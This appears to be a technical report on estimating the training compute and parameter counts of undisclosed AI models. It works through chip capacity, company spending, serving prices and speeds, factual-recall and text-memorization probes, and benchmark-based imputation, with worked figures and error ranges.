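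The headline figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is better treated as a ceiling for a run of this size than as a central estimate. It assumes 40% utilization, which is typical of 16-bit training, but applies it to the 8-bit peak. The same method would have doubled the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which achieved 20% of its 8-bit peak. At that rate, the same 300 megawatts would yield about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A leading American developer with better networking and another year or more of practice may well exceed 20%, but 40% is a demanding assumption.

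### Converting money into compute

Company accounts offer another route, because spending on compute buys chip-hours. Denain and Wu use the relationship to turn FLOP into dollars, and it works equally well in reverse:

C ≈ (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization

At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. In that time, H800s running at 25% of their 16-bit peak would perform 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the estimate for GPT-4.

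Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for pretraining, utilization of 15–35%. The $100 million would buy 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the lowest price and highest utilization, but 1.8 × 10²⁵ at the highest price and lowest utilization. These estimates differ by a factor of almost five, even if the spending figure is exact. If the developer spent the money on reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, it would get a fifth of the operations it would get at 25%.

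A contract's total price can be misleading when it covers several things. According to Rolfes, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, but that fee covers capacity at a second site, Colossus 2, as well as the 220,000 chips. Dividing the fee by those chips alone would greatly overstate their hourly price. A company that buys its chips spreads the cost over several years in its accounts, so the expense it reports for one quarter may bear little relation to what it would have paid to rent them.

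### How much research compute reaches the final run

Even an accurate figure for a company's research spending gives only an upper bound on the training compute of its models, because the company also spends on smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data generation and training models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much research and development (R&D) spending went to the final runs of released models, including post-training, at three companies. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

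| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted the estimated training compute of each released model into dollars and compared the total with the spending in the accounts. They matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for training some months before releasing the model.

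The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. That figure is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers fees to outside providers but omits research run on its own hardware.

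Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote a larger share to final runs, because they can copy what worked elsewhere and skip many failed experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would be one way to save on research. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally. A share borrowed from one company may therefore not suit another, even if the two look similar.

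The percentages are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations is probably higher. During experiments, chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers debug, whereas developers work hard to keep them busy in a final run. If OpenAI's final runs used chips twice as efficiently as its other research, 9.6% of the spending would have bought about 17.5% of the operations.

Using these shares to estimate compute is partly circular. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai started as FLOP estimates, which Denain and Wu converted to dollars using assumed prices and utilization. Multiplying another company's budget by one of these shares and converting the result back to FLOP reuses those assumptions, so it is not an independent check on them.

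### Anthropic's public filing

In March 2026, Denain and Wu named stock market listings as their best source on compute spending and hoped for more from the leading American companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the first such filing from a developer of that size. It reports compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

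The most useful addition for estimating training compute is a breakdown of Anthropic's compute spending by purpose. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the money went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. If all the spending that didn't go to serving customers was for research, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on research in six months, more than OpenAI spent in all of 2024.

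An outsider can then estimate spending on final runs by applying the shares that Denain and Wu found, 9.6% to 22.6%, to the $6 billion, which gives $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% of an H100's 16-bit peak, that would buy 3 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, divided among all the models whose final runs took place in those months. The calculation is rough, and the price is its weakest part. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that the company spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from both Nvidia and AMD. Each has its own peak speed and price, and Anthropic may pay much less or much more than the market rate for an H100.

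The price of compute can also change quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first two quarters combined, according to the investor research site Sacra. But Anthropic attributed a fall in its margins mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual. About half of the quarter's expense therefore bought fewer chip-hours per dollar, so estimating the growth in compute from the growth in spending would give too high a figure.

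Anthropic's commitments for future years are even less informative. Forlini puts them at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Downing's headline refers to $800 billion in contracts. Some of the agreements last as long as 20 years and others do not begin until 2028 or later, so neither total can be used to estimate the compute for a current model.

The split between research and customers does help to test whether OpenAI could have done the 300-megawatt run. If its fleet grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts. Three months at 300 megawatts would have taken 6% of that year's capacity, or 9% of the research portion if OpenAI divides its compute roughly as Anthropic does. In 2024, the final runs of all OpenAI's released models together took 9.6% of its research spending. OpenAI could therefore have done a 300-megawatt run in 2025, but if final runs took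 the same share of research as in 2024, there would have been little left for any other model's final run.

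## Inferring the size of an undisclosed model from its price, speed and knowledge

A developer's chips and budget limit how much compute it could have put into a model, but outsiders can't use them to determine the model's size, which is needed to count operations with 6ND. Users of a closed model can still see its price per token and how quickly it produces text, and they can test how many obscure facts it gets right and how accurately it completes famous texts. Researchers have used all of these observations to estimate parameter counts, though estimates for a single model often differ severalfold.

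### Why larger models produce text more slowly

A language model generates text one token at a time, so a response of n tokens takes n forward passes in sequence. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that extra chips cannot remove any of those passes.

At each step, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. When they serve only one user, this takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the shortest possible time per token is roughly

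time per token ≈ active parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

Nvidia's H200 chip can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so a server with eight of them can read 38.4 terabytes a second. The dense Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes when stored as 8-bit numbers. Reading that much takes the server about 10.5 milliseconds, which limits it to 95 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 has only 37 billion active parameters, and the same calculation gives about 1,000 tokens a second. No real service would get close to that on such a server, because the chips also have to exchange results many times per token, and those delays are barely shorter for smaller models. Speed is therefore more useful for distinguishing between large models than between small ones.

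Serving one user at a time would be very expensive, so providers process many requests together in a batch. The chips then read each parameter once per step for the whole batch. A larger batch makes each token cheaper but slows every user's output, so a provider can offer the same model at many combinations of price and speed.

Batching also complicates the estimate for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. If tokens were spread evenly and independently across experts, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of them, and the chips would have to read nearly the whole model at every step. The time spent reading memory would then depend mostly on the total number of parameters, while the amount of arithmetic would still depend on the number of active ones.

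Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a formal model of these trade-offs that accounts for the chips' arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of the network between them, and fixed delays. For any cost per token, it searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the language model among chips to find the fastest output. Erdil checked the predictions against the measured performance of companies that sell access to models. To estimate the size of a closed model, an outsider looks for a size at which the provider could offer the observed speed and price and still make a plausible profit.

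### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known estimates of this kind are in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024), which compared OpenAI's models using the prices and speeds of the time.

| Model | Output speed, tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
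| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

GPT-4o was much faster than GPT-4 Turbo and cost a third as much, which suggested that it was a smaller model. To estimate its size, Erdil took GPT-4's reported size of 1.8 trillion parameters, assumed that an H200 cost $3 an hour, and calculated how fast and cheaply a provider could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it.

Rough arithmetic shows why GPT-4 itself did not match the price and speed. At $3 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour. If output tokens bring in $10 per million, the server has to produce 667 tokens a second to cover its cost, which is about seven users at 100 tokens a second each. But a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would not fit in the server's memory in an 8-bit format. The provider would need more chips for each copy of the model, and therefore more users at the same high speed to pay for them.

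Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters, and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic might just have broken even on Claude 3.5 Sonnet if the model was as large as GPT-4 and the service was very well optimised. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, which suggested a smaller model, and guessed about 400 billion parameters after also considering that the model's speed held up well with inputs of 100,000 tokens.

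Neither company has confirmed these figures, and both estimates depend on GPT-4's size, which comes from a leak. Scaling GPT-4 down also keeps its ratio of active to total parameters. If GPT-4o used a smaller share of its parameters per token than GPT-4, it could have had many more than 200 billion in total and still run at the same speed. Erdil's broader conclusion, that leading models had shrunk since GPT-4 as developers tried to make them cheaper to run, is more reliable than either estimate.

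### Unknown margins and faster serving

An estimator who makes a wrong assumption about how a company serves its model will get the wrong size, sometimes by a large factor.

| Wrong assumption | Example | Effect on the inferred active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Profit margin | 80% when the estimator assumed 50% | 2.5 times too high, judging by price |
| Number format | 4-bit when the estimator assumed 8-bit | Half the true figure, judging by speed |
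| Speculative decoding | Three tokens per pass instead of one | A third of the true figure, judging by speed |
| Batch size | Larger than the estimator assumed | Too high judging by speed, too low judging by price |

Speculative decoding lets a large model output more than one token per forward pass. A small, fast model, or an extra module like the one in DeepSeek-V3, predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass on average, it generates text up to three times as fast with no change in its size.

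Margins are just as hard to determine, even for specialists. In January 2026, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho used GPT-5 as a case study in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, but by March new information had led them to raise their estimate of inference costs.

Prices also reflect how much a company wants new customers. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. If price were proportional to size, Opus would be 2.5 times as large as Grok based on input prices and 4.2 times as large based on output prices. But SpaceXAI advertised its low price, so part of the gap may come from SpaceXAI accepting a smaller profit margin.

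### Claude Opus in 2026

The price of input tokens is easier to interpret than the price of output tokens, because a chip can process an entire input in parallel and spends most of its time on arithmetic. Each input token takes about two operations per active parameter. An H100 that costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 7.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The $5 that Anthropic charges for a million input tokens would therefore pay for

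5 × (7.1 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (2 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹²

or 1.8 trillion active parameters, if Anthropic made no profit on them. With a margin of 80%, the figure falls to about 360 billion, and with 90% to about 180 billion. Using the 8-bit peak would double all three. If Opus had only 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same million tokens would cost about 14 cents to process and the margin would be 97%. The price is good evidence against several trillion active parameters, but it cannot distinguish between 50 billion and 500 billion without some knowledge of the margin.

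Comparing Opus with an open model on the same cloud removes some of the uncertainty about hardware, since both may run on similar chips. Opus's active parameter count can be estimated by multiplying the open model's active parameters by the ratio of its speed to Opus's. For example, if DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced tokens twice as fast as Opus, the estimate for Opus would be about 100 billion active parameters. This is a fair estimate only if the provider uses the same number format, similar batches and the same amount of speculative decoding for both models. These may differ even on the same cloud, and the chips may differ too, since a large cloud may offer several generations.

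Server memory gives a rough idea of a model's total parameter count. Amazon's largest Trainium 2 servers have 64 chips and about 6 terabytes of memory. If Anthropic serves Opus on one of these and leaves half of the memory for users' conversations, the other half can hold about 3 trillion parameters in an 8-bit format. The model could be much smaller, or larger if Anthropic stores it in 4-bit numbers or spreads it over several servers.

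Opus's price history is also ambiguous. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, but $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5, which also ran faster than the first Opus 4. A smaller model would explain both changes, but so would a model of the same size on newer servers with more memory.

### Testing factual recall

In April 2026, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published a method for estimating a model's size that does not depend on how a company serves or prices it. His test, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, consists of questions about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a minor university opened. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so how many it can recall should depend on how many parameters it has.

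The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. They come from a language model, the Wikidata database, records of computer scientists' publications and a small set that Li wrote or had collected earlier. One easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*. Harder ones include when the National Pingtung University of Education was founded and which field a little-known researcher works in.

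Li set the tiers with six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The hardest tier contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. Another language model grades the answers, and the final score is the average over the seven tiers.

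In the revised version of the study, Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rises by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in total parameters. This relationship has an R² of 0.91, which means that it accounts for 91% of the variation in the models' scores. Inverting it gives

parameters in billions ≈ 10^((score − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

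GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. A score five percentage points higher would double the estimate.

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction band extends about 3.2 times in either direction, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters. Estimates for the largest models are even less certain, because the open models at that end of the fit come in only two sizes, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and any larger estimate is an extrapolation.

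Factual recall has an important advantage over ordinary benchmarks as a measure of model size, because better training methods alone do not make a newer model look larger. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, open models of a given size have improved by about two percentage points a month. Li found no comparable improvement in factual recall, and Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran the study with Li's code, got the same result under every variation they tried.

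### The effect of refusals

Developers train some models to decline a question when the answer is uncertain. Li's test gives no credit for a refusal, even if the model could have answered correctly, so the test underestimates the size of these models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, for example, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the earlier model. If these refusals were ignored, the drop in score would imply that Sonnet 4 had less than a twentieth as many parameters. Refusals also affect the revised estimates for later versions of Opus, which are 1.6 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, 740 billion for Opus 4.7 and 240 billion for Opus 4.8. Li treats the figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds, which seems right.

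The recall scores give no sign that Opus shrank when its price fell by two-thirds between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Li's revised estimates are about 850 billion parameters for Opus 4.1 and 890 billion for Opus 4.5, but the bands are so wide that Opus could still have shrunk considerably.

### What happened to GPT-5.5's 9.7 trillion parameters

The first version of Li's study estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly. Benjamin and Lawrence then found two problems in the study, and correcting both reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

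One problem was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero in a tier. Li's paper stated that the published results kept these negative scores, but the code replaced them with zero. This mainly raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. Without the replacement, models with under 1 billion parameters averaged about −0.39 and those with over 500 billion about 0.51. With it, the averages were 0.05 and 0.57. Because the same range of model sizes now covered a much narrower range of scores, a given increase in score at the top implied a far larger increase in parameters.

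Some of the questions were also flawed. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of them, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and only Greenland counted as correct, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Another listed "programming languages" as the correct field for Dan Suciu, whose best-known work is on databases.

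Correcting both problems widened the prediction band from a factor of 3 to a factor of 5.7 in either direction. Benjamin and Lawrence took the sevenfold change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices, and did not offer 1.5 trillion parameters as GPT-5.5's true size. Li largely agreed, and published ten variants of the calculation that put GPT-5.5 between 1.9 trillion and 10.4 trillion. He added that the method could not yet reliably determine the size of closed models.

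Li's revised version removes 89 questions and no longer deducts points for wrong answers. The table gives the central estimates, in trillions of parameters. Where Li tested a model both with and without extended reasoning, his figures use the higher score.

| Model | Li, first version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
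| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Part of the fall in the GPT-5.5 estimate, from 9.7 trillion to 4.7 trillion parameters, remains hard to explain. One of the ten variants had already dropped the penalty for wrong answers, and it gave 7.6 trillion. Li reports that removing the faulty questions moved the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so neither change accounts for the further fall from 7.6 trillion to 4.7 trillion. The original figure is still inside the revised band, but it is no longer Li's best estimate, and quoting it as a measurement would be misleading.

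Thompson (2026), who maintains a large table of estimated model sizes, put Opus 4.6 at about 5 trillion parameters and listed Li's first estimate of 5.3 trillion as a match. Li's revised estimate is less than a third of the first, so the two sources no longer agree.

There is at least one outside check on estimates for the largest models. In November 2025, Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Li's revised estimates for the two earlier models are 2.1 trillion and 2.0 trillion, about a third too low but well within the band. Thompson had estimated 3 trillion for each before the announcement. This is impressive, but it is difficult to know which method produced the match, because Thompson combines prices, benchmark scores, hardware and rumours with private information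 from several developers.

### Completing famous texts

Questions about obscure facts need an answer key that someone has checked. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) avoids this by giving a model a few words from a famous text and asking for the next one. Almost every developer's training data contains *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, often many times, and larger models tend to memorize more of them.

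The test uses 37 such texts and fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens. For each length, it samples 100 random places in each text and uses five different prompts to get the next word from the model. The model is scored as correct at a given place if any of the five prompts produces the right word. Four recent and obscure texts provide a baseline for how well the model predicts ordinary prose. The full test uses 123,000 prompts per model.

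Nikolić reduces the results to a single score and fits a curve relating that score to size, using 19 dense open models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size. A separate statistical test compares two models to decide which is larger. When it finds that one is larger, it is correct about 90% of the time.

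The method works much less well for mixture-of-experts models, and most large open models now have this design. For these, Nikolić reports only a lower bound, which is the larger of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. The bound held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in the study, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. It was 111 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and 405 billion for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, although both models have about 1 trillion.

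Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model should never look larger than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but the curve gave 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion. The estimate therefore had to be halved to serve as a lower bound.

| Closed model | Lower bound on total parameters |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion |
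| Gemini 3 Flash | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion |

The bounds follow each company's own product tiers, with Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku, but they are weaker evidence for comparisons between companies. Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have the same bound of 405 billion parameters. But MiMo-V2-Pro, which has about 1 trillion parameters, also has that bound, so GPT-5.4 could easily be several times the size of GPT-4o. The bound repeats partly because the largest dense models available for comparison have 405 billion parameters.

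The test requires models that can answer without a separate reasoning stage, which rules out some of the most capable ones. A developer could also lower its model's score by training it not to reproduce famous texts. Refusals seem to affect the results less than they affect Li's, though. Li's test makes Claude Haiku 4.5 look smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Nikolić's bound rises from 35 billion parameters for the older model to 49 billion for the newer one.

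For GPT-4o, all three methods are compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters. Nikolić's lower bound is below that figure, and Li's revised formula gives about 390 billion based on GPT-4o's score of 65.4%, with a range of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Li's first version gave 720 billion, with a range that started at 241 billion and so excluded Erdil's estimate.

### From total to active parameters

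Recall and memorization mainly reflect a model's total parameters, because any of its experts may hold a given fact. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall scores and active parameters only 41%. The difference may be smaller than it looks because, as Benjamin and Lawrence point out, most of these models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and a range that narrow makes any relationship appear weaker. In the first version of the study, predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active parameters.

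Price and speed depend more on a model's active parameters than on its total parameters, although the total affects them through memory and large batches. Experts that a token isn't routed to do no computation for it, so the N in 6ND counts only active parameters. Price and speed are therefore more directly useful than knowledge for estimating training compute.

To use a recall estimate in the formula, an outsider therefore has to guess what share of the model's parameters is active for each token. This share varies widely among open models. It is about 3% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 16% in one version of Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters in total and the same active share as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 144 billion are active. Putting all 4.7 trillion into 6ND would then overestimate its pretraining compute by a factor of 33, even with the correct number of training tokens.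 With ERNIE's share, about 740 billion would be active and the overestimate would be a factor of 6.

### Tracing Claude Mythos's 10 trillion parameters

Many circulating parameter counts do not come from any of these methods. In spring 2026, several websites reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, and most readers would have taken the repetition as confirmation.

Smith's *Leaked Details Reveal Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos 5' as 10-Trillion Parameter Model* attributes the 10-trillion-parameter figure to a leaked draft of an Anthropic blog post. But the page is labeled "AI-Generated", and the only source it names is a YouTube video by the channel WorldofAI. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traces the claim to the website Geeky Gadgets and notes that no Anthropic announcement or technical paper supports it.

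The leak was real. Fortune (2026) found the draft in an unsecured data store and told Anthropic, which blamed human error and closed off access. The passage Fortune quotes describes a new tier of models as "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models", without a parameter count. The Decoder quotes the same comparison from two versions of the draft, and quotes the model's name as "Claude Mythos". The pages with the 10 trillion figure call it "Claude Mythos 5", a further sign that some of their information came from elsewhere.

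The websites thus rely on a video, which relies on a document whose quoted description doesn't include the 10 trillion figure. Anthropic's draft supports only the claim that Mythos is larger than Opus. A model with 10 trillion parameters would be possible, since in an 8-bit format it would take up about half the memory of a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's GB300s, but that shows only that Anthropic could serve such a model. The figure also falls within Li's band for another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, but that band is too wide to support it, running from 1.1 trillion to 11.2 trillion.

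People can also apply an estimate to a different model when they repeat it. Thompson cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters to support that figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the sentence Thompson quotes from Erdil's article is about GPT-4o.

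## Combining the evidence into one estimate with error bars

Someone with a chip count, a price and a recall score for the same model still needs to combine them into one estimate of its training compute, with a range that reflects how far each could be wrong. Benchmark scores are the weakest evidence, but they may be the only evidence available for a new closed model.

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

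Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests. Epoch AI uses this relationship in reverse to impute compute, which means inferring it from a model's scores instead of from its inputs. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores of models whose compute it already knows:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (log C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the value of log C halfway up the curve, and k sets the steepness. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, the floor is about 25% on a test with four options per question, because a model can guess, and errors in the questions can keep the ceiling below 100%. Solving for compute gives

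log C = m + (1 ÷ k) × ln((score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − score))

The estimator uses each benchmark's curve to convert the unknown model's score into a compute estimate, then takes the median of these estimates. Benchmarks that the model has nearly solved are of little use, because the curve is almost flat near its ceiling, so a small change in score changes the estimate a lot. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, going from 97% to 98% raises the estimate of log C about eight times as much as going from 60% to 61%.

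Epoch AI used several benchmarks to impute 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024. A cruder calculation with only GPQA Diamond shows why it used more than one. Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Claude 3 Opus scored 48%. The table shows the estimates that slope gives from three different starting points.

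| Reference model | Its compute (FLOP) | Its score | Implied compute for Claude 3 Opus (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |

The highest estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, because the three developers' models scored very differently for the compute they used. Epoch AI limits this problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which would rule out GPT-4 here. Scores also vary by chance. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of 3 points for Claude 3 Opus's score, which on this slope corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute.

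To test the full method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated them from the rest.

| Left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
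| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, and Epoch AI puts the 90% range of errors at factors of 1.1 to 5.0. An average error would put Claude 3 Opus's training compute as low as 7 × 10²⁴ or as high as 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its scores alone are not enough to show that it passed 10²⁵.

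Epoch AI's imputed figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, can be checked against a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour, with the chips running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, $30 million to $50 million buys 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The imputed figure is at the top of that range, which is about as close a match as can be expected given the method's past accuracy.

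### Better training and circular evidence

The curves give accurate estimates only if the unknown model turned compute into scores about as efficiently as the models used to fit them. Newer models are usually more efficient. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 all outscored older models with the same training compute, so a curve fitted to the older models would overestimate the training compute of these three. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models whose compute it had imputed.

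Post-training can cause a larger error in compute estimates based on capability scores. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's loss curve alongside OpenAI's. According to a summary by the Japanese news site oaoage, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902) but also a lower score (137 versus 149). Estimating compute from those scores would suggest that o3 had the larger training run, although GPT-4.5's loss suggests far more pretraining.

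Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. If so, a curve fitted to non-reasoning models could overestimate a reasoning model's compute about tenfold. Epoch AI does not impute compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also use extra compute when they answer.

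Researchers also cannot use imputed figures to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the method assumes that it does, and more data would not fix this. If plotted against its benchmark scores, Claude 3 Opus's imputed compute would fall close to the curve because it was calculated from that curve. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from studies of compute and benchmarks, and left Claude 3 Opus's compute blank in its own GPQA Diamond data.

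The same caution applies to combined scores. Claude 3 Opus scores 126.51 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.19 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. These scores are consistent with the models' similar compute estimates but don't independently confirm them, because the estimate for Claude 3 Opus also came from benchmark scores.

### GPT-5's pretraining

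For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Epoch AI counted operations instead. OpenAI has published neither input, so Epoch AI took about 100 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Because 30 trillion tokens is a minimum, Epoch AI's median estimate of pretraining compute is higher, near 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to 50 trillion tokens with 100 billion active parameters.

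The inputs look reasonable compared with other evidence. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so 30 trillion is a cautious minimum for a leading American developer. Li's revised recall test gave an estimate of about 2 trillion total parameters for GPT-5. If 100 billion of those were active, the share would be 5%, close to that of DeepSeek-V3. Neither comparison rules out a model with half or twice as many active parameters.

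### How the errors combine

Suppose GPT-5's active parameter and training token counts are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The model would then probably have between 50 billion and 200 billion active parameters and have been trained on between 25 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, although 25 trillion is slightly below Epoch AI's minimum.

Multiplying the two lowest values gives a quarter of the central estimate, and multiplying the two highest gives four times as much. Both extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because each input would have to be far off in the same direction. For independent errors that are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor f comes from the separate factors a and b:

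(ln f)² = (ln a)² + (ln b)²

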